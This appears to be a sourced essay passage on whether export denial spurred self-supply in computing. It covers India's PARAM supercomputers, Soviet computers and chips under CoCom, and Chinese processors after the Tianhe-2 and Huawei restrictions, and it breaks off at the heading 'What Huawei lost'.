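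India first asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24, which Washington thought too advanced to release to India. In October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, India settled for the one-processor X-MP/14 at $20 million (*India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, Los Angeles Times). In an answer to the Rajya Sabha the next month, a minister said that the larger model was "not considered releasable" but that the smaller one had identical processors and met India's needs (*Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987).

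The terms of the sale barred India from using the machine for nuclear or space research, and American officials watched over it at the weather centre in New Delhi until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*. In 1992 the Indian press reported that the centre had turned away engineers working on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray's representatives cited this as proof that the safeguards worked. Denial therefore delayed the forecasters' access to the machine and kept the weapons designers from using it at all.

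India never received a second Cray. Cray built a $10 million X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in about 1990, but the US government spent two years arguing over how to keep it away from weapons work. It proposed stationing Cray staff at the institute, but India refused and pulled out in December 1992. Auerbach (1993) reported in the Washington Post article *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that the machine was on Cray's factory floor, where staff were using it to test spare parts. Nobody else wanted to buy the machine, whose technology was by then 11 years old.

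### Building the PARAM

In 1987 India decided to develop its own supercomputer. Patnaik attributes the decision to the delays over the weather machine and to a belief that Indian scientists could do it. In August 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), later based in Pune, and gave it three years to reach a peak of 1 gigaflops (1,000 megaflops). Auerbach describes the programme as a response to licensing battles in general, but it can only have been a response to the first one. C-DAC finished its machine more than a year before the Bangalore sale collapsed, which presumably made it easier for India to walk away.

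C-DAC built its PARAM 8000 from 256 small processors instead of copying the Cray. Each processor worked on part of a problem and exchanged results with the others. The processors were transputers, made by the British firm Inmos, with built-in links to connect them. Each had a peak of 4.25 megaflops, for a combined peak of slightly more than 1 gigaflops. Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing*, by a former deputy director at ISRO, notes that the American embargo did not cover the transputer because it was British.

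According to Patnaik, C-DAC imported only the chips and developed the rest of the machine itself, along with more than a million lines of software. This was easier than the Soviet approach of cloning Western computers, because India could openly buy the chips, the hardest part to make. C-DAC had a 64-processor prototype within two years and showed it at a conference in Zurich in 1990. It delivered the full machine in mid-1991, on time.

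The project took about 300 person-years. Estimates of its cost range from Rs 30 crore, the budget given in *Supercomputing in India*, a C-DAC presentation (Kuvelkar, 2019), to Patnaik's Rs 37.5 crore. Auerbach put the cost at $10 million and Patnaik at $12 million, but both seem to have converted at the weaker rupee rate of the 1990s. At the exchange rate implied by ISRO's rocket engine contract of January 1991, Rs 30–37.5 crore was $16–20 million, close to the price of the weather centre's Cray. Copies cost about $350,000 each.

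India would probably have built parallel computers without the refusal. The National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore had a four-processor machine, the Flosolver, running in 1986. The laboratory built it because it needed a faster computer for airflow problems and knew of similar work abroad. But the Flosolver was a small laboratory project, whereas C-DAC had a national budget, a deadline and 200 staff by the end of 1992. The dispute over the Cray probably explains most of that difference. The strong claim that denial speeds up self-supply is therefore quite plausible for skill in designing parallel systems, more so than for the cryogenic engine or the reactors.

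### Twenty-eight times as fast?

The figure of 28 seems to come from Auerbach, who wrote in March 1993 that the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy for Bangalore. The latest PARAM was the 8600, the successor to the 8000. It used Intel's i860 processor, with transputers to handle communication. Halan (1993), in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, gives the 8600 a peak of 6 gigaflops. Dividing that by 28 gives about 210 megaflops, roughly the peak of a single X-MP processor, so the comparison was almost certainly between peak speeds.

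Peak speed is what a computer would reach if its processors never had to wait for data or for one another. In real programs they do wait, and a machine with many processors usually loses more of its peak this way than a machine with one. The table gives speeds from Patnaik for PARAM and for Anupam, a parallel computer that India's main nuclear laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, built from Intel processors. The peak for the 16-node PARAM 8600 is a quarter of Halan's figure, because the full machine seems to have had 64 nodes.

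| Machine | Peak (megaflops) | Speed on real programs or tests (megaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| PARAM 8000, 256 transputers | about 1,090 | 100–200 |
| PARAM 8600, 16 nodes | about 1,500 | 100–200 |
| Anupam, 8 nodes | 800 | 52 on a standard test, 106 multiplying matrices |
| Anupam, 24 nodes | 2,400 | just over 160 on an airflow program |

These machines ran at 7 to 18 per cent of their peak speeds. If the Cray reached half its peak, or about 100 megaflops, the PARAM 8000 was one to two times as fast. The full 8600 was four to eight times as fast if it lost no efficiency in growing from 16 nodes to 64. The Cray figure is a guess, and the Cray would have run much more slowly on programs that did not suit vector processing. Even so, a 28-fold speed advantage on real work is very unlikely. Auerbach also wrote that the PARAM was far less powerful than the most advanced Crays.

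PARAM's performance depended on the program. ISRO found that an eight-node PARAM processed satellite radar images in 40 minutes, compared with 8 hours on an older VAX, but this does not show how PARAM compared with a Cray. Flosolver and a machine at the Bhabha centre had done less well because their processors spent too long exchanging data.

The weather centre's own forecasting program is a fairer comparison with the Cray, but its results on PARAM are disputed. Lokesh Bhasin, who had helped adapt the program for PARAM, told Martin and Raghuram in 1996 that the machine did not give exact results or stable performance. C-DAC's head, V.P. Bhatkar, replied that PARAM had met the benchmarks even though the program was written for a Cray. Neither man was neutral, since Bhasin had by then moved to Cray's parent company and Bhatkar was selling PARAMs.

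### Why the United States relaxed its controls

The United States measured computers for export in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, a unit roughly equal to peak megaflops. From 1991 any computer above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer and needed special safeguards. Washington raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994. Rules announced in October 1995 and adopted in January 1996 let civilian buyers in a group of countries including India, Russia and China import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Military and nuclear buyers still needed a licence for computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more.

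Indian officials saw the American concessions as a result of PARAM. *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them* (Siddhartha 1996), a set of slides for an Indian audience, lists the concessions alongside C-DAC's exports and its display at a Washington conference. It ends with "Strength respects strength", a line credited to the missile scientist A.P.J. Abdul Kalam. Lisa Kjaer, a Cray trade official, gave the officials' view some support when she told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. On paper, the PARAM 8000 was also at more than five times the limit of 195.

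But the 1994 and 1996 changes covered most of the world, and American industry had its own reasons to want them. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) credits lobbying by computer makers whose ordinary workstations had passed 195 MTOPS by 1993. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the Stanford University study that the US government commissioned for its 1995 review, reports that an employee of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics challenged President Clinton to lift the limit when he visited the company in 1993.

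Goodman and colleagues argued that the export limit should be no lower than the speed of the fastest computers that governments could no longer control or that target countries already had. In 1995 that floor was 4,000–5,000 MTOPS, based on widely sold machines. Indian computers were probably well below it. *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (US General Accounting Office, 1998) reported an estimate of about 2,000 MTOPS for PARAM, although India had not let American officials test it. American manufacturers also told the office that they had lost no sales to foreign competitors in the group of countries that included India. By 1996 C-DAC had sold about 30 machines, only four of them abroad.

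A companion report, the General Accounting Office's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), faulted the Stanford study for lacking evidence that such computers were uncontrollable. That criticism of the decision is not evidence that PARAM caused it. The spread of fast, cheap microprocessors, which also made PARAM possible, is a much better explanation.

### The 1998 sanctions

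C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000, with a peak speed of 100 gigaflops, on 28 March 1998, according to Frontline's *Towards teraflops*. India tested nuclear weapons that May, so the machine was not a response to the sanctions that followed.

In November 1998 the United States put Indian nuclear, missile and military bodies on its Entity List. Exporters needed a licence to send any item covered by US export rules to those involved in nuclear or missile work, and applications usually faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan Sanctions and Other Measures* (1998) applied the same presumption to any computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to a listed body, but allowed case-by-case review for other Indian buyers. These controls were narrower than those of the 1980s, and some of the trade they were meant to stop had already taken place. The Washington Post's *Made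 in America?* (1998) reported that Digital Equipment had shipped a supercomputer to the Indian Institute of Science in 1996, four years after India gave up on the Cray.

Geospatial World reports that, under the sanctions on ISRO, an airline's loading staff had to give up a 500-megabyte hard disk bound for India, and an American team came to inspect workstations because two centres had placed similar orders. ISRO responded by scrapping its workstations and running the same kind of software on ordinary servers with Intel processors, which were also American but lay outside the controls. The article also attributes ISRO's radar work on PARAM to the 1998 sanctions, but the machine used transputers, which suggests the work began several years earlier.

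### What is Indian in an Indian supercomputer

When Indian institutions could buy Crays again, many did. Even the Bhabha centre, which had built Anupam, was planning to buy one in 1996 because its own machines would need modification for some high-speed jobs. By 2019 four of India's five fastest computers were Crays, according to Kuvelkar, and C-DAC's best PARAM was seventh. The two fastest were for weather and climate research, one of them at the forecasting centre that had received the X-MP (Feldman 2018, *India Installs Multi-Petaflop Supercomputers at Two Weather and Climate Centers*). The third was at the Indian Institute of Science.

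C-DAC kept developing its own systems, and since 2015 the National Supercomputing Mission has paid for many more. The mission had installed 37 machines with a combined 40 petaflops (40 million gigaflops) by August 2025, according to India Strategic's *National Supercomputing Mission* (2025). The newest, PARAM Rudra, use servers designed and manufactured in India and Indian system software. C-DAC has also tested its own network, Trinetra, in a Rudra machine at Pune. Trinetra runs at 100 gigabits per second, while C-DAC's earlier PARAMNet networks ran at 100 megabits per second in 1997 and 10 gigabits by 2008.

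India's supercomputers still use largely imported processors, memory and accelerators. After the transputer, C-DAC used American processors from Intel and Sun, and no PARAM has run on an Indian one, whereas China built its Sunway TaihuLight around a Chinese chip. A defence laboratory in Hyderabad did design one part of a processor, an arithmetic chip, for its own parallel machine. The chip raised the speed of each node from 0.33 to 0.75 megaflops, but when the laboratory switched to an imported SPARC processor, each node reached 4.5 megaflops. C-DAC's AI machine AIRAWAT, which ranked 75th in the world in 2023, runs on accelerators from the American firm Nvidia.

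India came to supply its own system designs, software and, more recently, servers and networking equipment, but not its own chips. Technology denial gave it little reason to work on chips, because first Britain and then the United States kept selling them to it. The government first offered large subsidies for chipmaking, about $10 billion, in December 2021.

India's access to AI chips now depends on decisions in Washington. The US controls of October 2022 targeted China, but Bhandari (2023) points out in *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls* that the related Japanese and Dutch rules name no country, so a sale to India may need a licence too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have capped AI chip exports to most countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before the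 caps took effect, and turned to separate deals, such as with Gulf states that had promised large investments in return.

Bhandari noted for CFR in 2025 that the United States exported less than $200 million a year in goods to India under licences. He suspected that the rules discourage companies from applying. For computers, a likelier explanation is that most sales no longer need a licence, particularly since the United States relaxed its requirements for India again in August 2018.

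## The Soviet Union's computers and chips under CoCom

India could openly buy the processors for its supercomputer and had to develop only the rest. CoCom, the Western export-control committee, denied the Soviet Union much more, restricting advanced chips, the machines for making them and the larger computers that used them. Soviet scientists built electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists did, according to an early CIA assessment. The state spent four decades trying to supply itself, but by the mid-1980s its main line of large computers still consisted of copies of IBM machines, which reached customers seven or eight years after the originals.

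### What CoCom controlled

CoCom set performance limits on computers and raised them as the technology improved. It measured mainframes (the large computers that organisations shared) by their "processing data rate", roughly the millions of bits a machine could handle per second. In July 1984 the members raised the ceiling by half, to 48, according to the press report *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. Some models in IBM's 4300 family probably became exportable as a result. The members also widened the embargo on designs and blueprints, so the Soviet Union would learn less about how to make the better machines it could now buy.

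American officials disagreed about how firm the ceiling was. According to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, a January 1985 report, one Commerce Department official denied that CoCom had agreed on any "red line", though the department conceded that the limit existed in practice. Schrage (1984) reported in *Computer Export Rules Due* that the department was also about to tighten its rules on advanced software and loosen them for simple personal computers.

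A good deal of equipment reached the Soviet Union legally. CoCom members could ask to sell a listed item if it had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach the military. These exceptions ran into the thousands each year during détente in the 1970s, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China. In 1975 the Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers, worth about $5 million each, for its international reservations, Time reported. In 1978 the US Commerce Department refused fewer than 5 per cent of licence applications for exports to the Soviet Union, but that figure leaves out sales for which companies never applied because they expected a refusal.

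### From Soviet designs to copies of IBM

The best Soviet computer of the 1960s, the BESM-6, came close to the Western state of the art, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). But the Soviet Union made few of them, and its many other models could not run one another's programs. In 1970 a single ministry was due to make 800 computers of 13 different types. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, warned the leadership that the United States made 22 times as many computers, with 65 times the computing power.

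IBM had meanwhile introduced the System/360 in 1964, a family of computers of different sizes that ran the same programs, so customers could move to a larger machine without rewriting their software. Soviet officials considered putting all their resources into their own designs, copying the best foreign machines, or buying licences along with the documents and equipment. The Ministry of the Radio Industry thought licences would be cheapest and fastest, and it won the argument for building a family of compatible computers based on foreign designs. In the end Soviet engineers cloned the System/360. Bodrova and Kalinov, in *How IBM Won*, attribute the choice partly to rivalry between departments and to leaders who did not see how important computers would become.

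The date of the decision is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior Soviet scientist had leaked it about ten years earlier. The official history dated it to December 1969, when the Soviet Union and five East European countries agreed to develop the machines together. They called the machines the Unified System, or Ryad ("series").

Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025), in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, found that a government decree of 30 December 1967 planned a large increase in home production of computers, including Soviet designs. By 1975 the country was to make 24,300 computers, build 40 new plants and rebuild 56. Many Russian historians blame the decree for ending Soviet computer design, but its text became available to researchers only in 2025. After issuing the decree, the government cut the money to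 little more than a third of what it had promised. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya's follow-up, *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (2026), suggests that the leadership wanted the funds for new oil and gas fields in western Siberia.

Central planning could hide a failure, as it did in 1971. Measured in rubles, the computer industry beat its target by 14 per cent, mainly by shipping extra components and small engineering computers. But it made only 5 of the 20 planned machines of the first Unified System model and none of the next one up. Chips had arrived six to eight months late. The new computers delivered in 1972 often came without software, and six went unused at one ministry as a result. Each cost 50 per cent more than an older, more powerful Soviet computer. Soviet chips cost far more than the world price, and the East European partners used American, French, West German and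 Japanese chips in machines that were supposed to reduce dependence on the West.

### Zelenograd and the embargoed machines

Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow, was the centre of the Soviet chip effort. According to Asia Times (2022), Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, American engineers who had spied for the Soviet Union and then defected, proposed the centre in 1962. Copying started early here too. The CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) says that a Soviet researcher returned from a year in Pennsylvania with one of the first chips Texas Instruments sold, and the head of Soviet microelectronics ordered his engineers to copy it.

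To copy a chip, engineers have to trace its connections, understand how they fit together, and master the processing steps that produced it. They also need similar machines, and Soviet factories could not make enough good ones. In January 1976 the CIA issued a report titled *USSR Seeks to Build Advanced Semiconductor Industry with Embargoed Western Machinery*. American and West German firms helped the Soviet Union equip its most advanced chip plant. In other cases, Soviet agents set up dummy companies, bribed customs officials, or paid middlemen to order goods and send them on.

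The fullest American account of this effort is a September 1985 paper that Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, circulated with his *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985). It describes two programmes. The commission in charge of weapons production ran one, which collected single samples and documents for designers to copy and had a budget of about half a billion rubles a year. The other diverted manufacturing equipment in bulk, including more than 2,500 pieces for making chips between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. According to the paper, most Soviet chips were modelled on Western ones, and the Soviet version of Intel's 8080A processor kept part of the American part number.

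### How many years behind

American agencies estimated the Soviet lag several times, but they did not always measure the same thing.

| Date | What the estimate compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | Number of computers made | 22 times fewer |
| Mid-1970s | Microelectronics (US Defense Department) | 10–12 years |
| 1978 | Electronics (head of the department's export controls) | 2–5 years |
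| Mid-1980s | Microelectronics (US Defense Department) | 4–6 years |
| 1984 | Microprocessors (CIA) | 4–6 years |
| 1984 | Memory chips (CIA) | 3–5 years |
| 1984 | Mainframes (CIA) | 7–8 years |
| 1984 | Magnetic disk storage (CIA) | about 10 years |

The CIA's figures, from its *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), compare when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. They understate the Soviet lag because a few working units count as much as mass production. Allowing for quantity, quality and value for money, the agency added about four years to the gap in mainframes. Western companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. By 1981 the American company DEC had installed almost 100,000 of its PDP-11 minicomputers, while the Soviet maker of two PDP-11 copies hoped to reach 1,000 minicomputers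 a year by 1982.

Both generations of the Unified System trailed their IBM models by seven or eight years, so the Soviet lag in computers did not grow when measured in years. But American memory chips went from about one thousand bits in the early 1970s to 256 thousand by 1984, so a constant lag in years meant an ever larger gap in what the machines could do. In microelectronics the lag in years may even have shrunk. The Defense Department said it had fallen from 10–12 years to 4–6, and credited the drop to Soviet theft and smuggling. However, the department was arguing for tighter controls at the time, so it had a reason to make the losses look large, and the 1978 estimate of two to five years is hard to reconcile with a gap of ten.

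The CIA expected the gap to widen again in the later 1980s. The paper that Gates circulated attributes this to the growing number of connections on chips, which would make copying each chip take longer and require better Western equipment.

### Why rockets went better

Soviet industry did supply itself in other fields where the West tried to deny it technology. The 1985 paper rated it equal to the West or slightly better in materials, explosives and sensors for tanks, artillery and anti-aircraft missiles. Its rockets were good enough that the United States spent two years blocking the transfer of one engine to India. CoCom controlled munitions as well as computers, so denial alone cannot explain why the results differed between the two.

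The Soviet Union built between five and ten of its large Elbrus computers a year, about as many as Cray sold of its supercomputers, though the Elbrus was much slower. Building a few expensive machines for the military, as with rockets, suited the Soviet system, but chipmaking depends on volume. A factory that makes millions of chips quickly finds out which steps spoil them and raises its yield, the share that work. American manufacturers told the CIA that they owed much of their progress to high-volume production.

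Computers also need many more specialised suppliers than rockets do. A rocket programme can run its own workshops, and Soviet leaders could assign the best materials and engineers to a few priority projects. A computer family needed chips, disks, tape drives, printers, pure metals and software from different ministries, and a delay in any one held up the whole machine. The largest model in the first Unified System series was postponed to the second series because its chips arrived late and then overheated.

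The pace of technical progress probably mattered most. The 1960s rocket engine that India bought was still useful in 1991, but a computer of that age was obsolete. After ten years of catching up, a country could be close to the state of the art in rocketry but several generations behind in chips.

### How much of the lag was CoCom's doing

CoCom was older than the computer industry, so there is no period without controls to compare with. The best substitute is what happened when Western technology did arrive. In December 1976 a Japanese company delivered a complete factory in Yerevan, Soviet Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, an expensive type that resists radiation. The deal included enough documentation to build duplicates. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, more than the Japanese plants, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 per cent of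 capacity. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals. The Japanese company had stopped making plated-wire memory by the end of 1976.

The Soviet Union had similar trouble with chemical plants, which it bought openly. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the economist Philip Hanson, who found that imported equipment led to lasting dependence instead of Soviet copies. In one case, Soviet managers made a British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise.

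These cases support the view that the Soviet system was the main problem. The CIA's list of causes includes managers who gained little from taking risks, excessive secrecy, and factories that had no part in designing what they were supposed to build. Civilian demand was also weak. Time noted that the Soviet State Bank, the world's largest, had no modern computer system for processing cheques. Officials also feared that computers would loosen their control over information. Moscow itself decided in 1967 to copy IBM's computers, and Moscow cut the funding for that work. Copying saved research and gave Soviet users ready-made software, but the Soviet Union could start on each generation only after IBM had finished it.

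The evidence that CoCom mattered is strongest for chips. If illegally acquired equipment did cut the lag by about six years, tighter enforcement would have left a longer lag. The 1985 paper also reports that Soviet collectors fully or partly met only about a third of their requests each year, and cites this as a sign that Western controls had some effect. Hanson thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. A reasonable guess is that CoCom set the Soviet Union back a few years in chips and the most powerful computers, and less in ordinary mainframes, where late software and poor planning caused much of the lag.

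Very little evidence suggests that denial sped up Soviet self-supply, though it did give Soviet manufacturers a protected market. In 1971 IBM was offering Czechoslovakia reconditioned System/360 machines at a quarter of their original price, and the director of the Unified System's coordination centre complained to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, about such offers. Under free trade, many customers would presumably have accepted them, and the Unified System might have been smaller. But protection did not make the Soviet Union independent of Western technology, and in the early 1980s its weapons designers' requests for that technology were growing by about 15 per cent a year.

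### What the case implies for China

Recent writers disagree about how effective the controls were. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom in effect worked, and notes that people at the time also complained constantly that it did not. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a paper for the Hoover History Lab at Stanford, found no substantial evidence that controls had much effect on Soviet progress. It notes that the technology gap did not close after the United States loosened its controls in 1969 or after it tightened them again ten years later. The paper recommends controlling a short list of sensitive items that allies agree on, and argues that China shares some of the Soviet Union's weaknesses, such as poor links between universities and business.

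*Hard Then, Harder Now* puts more weight on the differences between the Soviet and Chinese cases. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so allies have much more to lose. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) adds that the Soviet Union's own isolation was a kind of export barrier and made the controls easier to enforce.

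The strongest reason to doubt the analogy is that Chinese firms are much better at using foreign technology. They compete for customers at home and abroad, and in solar cells and batteries they learned from foreigners and came to dominate the market. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that controls may therefore speed up Chinese innovation.

That conclusion is premature, because a country that can use foreign technology well also loses more when it is denied. The Soviet Union lost little when CoCom blocked a factory that it would have run at 5 per cent of capacity. A Chinese firm that would have run the factory well loses far more, though it also has a better chance of building a replacement. The Soviet case doesn't show which effect is larger, since Soviet industry was bad at both running such factories and building replacements.

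## Chinese processors before the AI chip controls

Before the AI chip controls of October 2022, the United States twice cut Chinese organisations off from advanced processors they were already using. In 2015 it refused Intel a licence to sell the chips for upgrading Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In 2019 and 2020 it cut off the telecoms and phone company Huawei, first from American goods and then from the Taiwanese factories that made its phone chips. Both had a Chinese replacement within about three years, but the supercomputer upgrade came roughly two years late, and Huawei's new chip was a generation behind the one it had lost.

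### The refused upgrade

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, built Tianhe-2 for a computing centre in Guangzhou. In June 2013 it ranked first in the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of supercomputers ordered by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of equations. It ran at 33.9 petaflops on Linpack and had a peak of 54.9. The machine used 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators, chips with many simple cores that do most of the arithmetic. According to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*, Intel gave a discount of nearly 70 per cent, and the plan for 2015 was to double the machine's peak to 110 petaflops with more Intel parts.

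In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to ship those parts to Inspur, the Chinese customer for the project. Intel applied and the department refused, as the company later told The Register (2015). In February 2015 the department added NUDT and three supercomputing centres to the Entity List. The notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), cites a belief that China used Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine for nuclear explosive work. The notice set a policy of reviewing licence applications case by case, which on paper is looser than the usual presumption of denial.

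In July 2015 Yutong Lu, who led the design of the Tianhe machines, told a conference in Germany that NUDT would use its own accelerator. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* reported that the upgrade had slipped from the end of 2015 to 2016, and reasoned that a chip due so soon must have been in development for some time. WikiChip, a reference site on processors, also dates the chip's planning to before the ban.

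The upgrade was delayed again. In September 2017 it was about a quarter complete, and NUDT expected to finish that November, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A will use proprietary accelerator, boast 94 petaflops peak* (2017). The new accelerator, the Matrix-2000, had a peak of 2.46 teraflops, against about 1 for the Intel part it replaced. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500, called it an impressive result for two years' work and put it at about the level of Intel's then-current accelerator, Knights Landing. He was slightly generous on both counts. The Matrix-2000 had about 70 per cent of the peak speed of Knights Landing, which was 3.46 teraflops, and the work took more than two years if NUDT began before the ban.

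Technology denial therefore delayed access to the faster machine by about two years, during which users still had the original Tianhe-2. The upgraded version had a peak of 95 petaflops instead of 110. NUDT supplied its own accelerators from 2017 but kept 35,584 Intel processors to run alongside them (Feldman, 2017, *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*). The denial probably led NUDT to supply its own accelerators sooner. It may already have been planning one, but it had intended to buy Intel's, and without the refusal its own chip would probably have waited for a later machine.

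### Sunway TaihuLight

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place in the TOP500 at 93 petaflops, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. All its main processors were Chinese. This was sixteen months after the Entity List notice, and denial appeared to have backfired.

The dates don't support that reading. The Jiangnan Computing Lab in Wuxi had been developing its ShenWei processors since at least 2006, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016), and TaihuLight's chip, the SW26010, was the fourth generation. The third, a 16-core chip, had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011, and *Shenwei-26010* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021), the designers' own account, describes the SW26010 as a development of it. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports that programmers had started work on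 a pilot system about a year before the launch, so engineers must have settled most of the design by the time of the ban.

The ban did not cover the builders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the Wuxi institute behind the ShenWei line to its Entity List only in June 2019. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) describes the institute as owned by a Chinese army research institute. In April 2021, BIS added the centre that hosts TaihuLight and the one that designed its chip (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

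Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, concluded that the embargo probably did not affect TaihuLight's schedule. He thought it had prompted a more concerted Chinese effort on processors, but also that an Intel upgrade would have taken Tianhe-2 to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. On that view, China would have had a machine this fast sooner without the embargo, though with American chips.

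TaihuLight's Linpack result also overstated how well it would run many scientific programs. Those programs spend most of their time fetching data from memory, whereas Linpack does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. A second test, HPCG, imitates such programs. The table uses the June 2016 results from HPCG (2016). The K computer was a Japanese machine from 2011.

| Machine | Peak (petaflops) | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of peak |
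|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight | 125.4 | 93.0 | 0.37 | 0.3% |
| Tianhe-2 | 54.9 | 33.9 | 0.58 | 1.1% |
| K computer | 11.3 | 10.5 | 0.55 | 4.9% |

On the HPCG benchmark, TaihuLight was slower than the K computer, which was five years older and had a tenth of its peak speed. TaihuLight's processor could do about 22 calculations in the time it took to read one byte from memory, compared with 7 for Intel's Knights Landing, so its cores often had to wait for data. The machine had 1.31 petabytes of memory, slightly less than the K computer, and used an older type of memory chip. Each computing core had only 64 kilobytes of fast storage, which programmers had to manage by hand.

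This design probably let the builders get so much peak speed from an old manufacturing process. The SW26010 used a 28-nanometre process, which the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had first offered in 2011, while Intel made Knights Landing at 14 nanometres. The Chinese chip still reached 3.06 teraflops, close to the Intel chip, because its designers used most of the available space for arithmetic and very little for moving data. Feldman points out that the machine's excellent energy efficiency, about 6 gigaflops per watt, would also have been lower with a normal amount of memory.

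Software was the other weakness. Existing programs ran slowly on TaihuLight and used only the 4 management cores of each 260-core chip. To use the other cores, programmers had to rewrite their code. According to Dongarra's 2016 slide presentation *International HPC Activities*, ten people worked on adapting an atmospheric model, which grew from 20,000 lines to 100,000. Still, six of the 35 programs then running on the machine used all of it, and three were among the six finalists for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputer applications. Dongarra wrote that TaihuLight was "not just a stunt machine". It cost about $280 million, including the building and the software.

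The ban seems to have had more influence on China's next generation of machines. Dongarra summarised the Chinese attitude after 2015 as "Anything but from the US" and noted a plan for an exascale computer (1,000 petaflops) without American chips. It is hard to tell how well that went, because Chinese owners began to disclose less. NUDT would not reveal the manufacturing process of the Matrix-2000 even in 2017. Press reports from 2021 described two Chinese exascale machines, but their owners did not submit them to the TOP500, which relies on voluntary entries. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, think that Chinese owners of AI supercomputers may have become more secretive too, but judge that this has not reduced the coverage of their data. China's fall in the public rankings is therefore weak evidence that its supercomputers got worse. No public tests like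 those of 2016 show whether its newer processors have fixed the memory problem.

### The rule that reached TSMC

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, citing an indictment that accused the company of evading US sanctions on Iran. It added 46 more affiliates that August. Huawei could still get its most important chips after the listing, because its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the Kirin processors for its best phones and TSMC made them in Taiwan.

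In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad, to close this route. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* sets out the change. A foreign-made chip now needed a US licence if it met three conditions:

- Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed it.
- The factory had made it with certain American equipment.
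- The seller knew that it was going to Huawei.

TSMC's factories could not run without American equipment, so every Kirin chip met all three. The rule gave factories 120 days to deliver chips already in production.

Huawei could still have bought chips designed by other companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security removed that option in August 2020 with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The rule covered any foreign product of the specified US technology, regardless of who designed it, if Huawei was a party to the sale or if the item would go into something that Huawei made or ordered.

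The Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, justified the May rule partly by accusing Huawei of undermining the 2019 listing "through an indigenization effort" that still depended on American technology. So US officials saw indigenization within a year of the listing and responded by widening the restrictions. But HiSilicon was much older than the listing, and Huawei already knew how to design a phone processor, though it had no factory to make one.

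TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders on 15 May 2020 (Frumusanu, *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*, 2020). Huawei had been its second-largest customer (Caixin, *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions*, 2020).

### What Huawei lost

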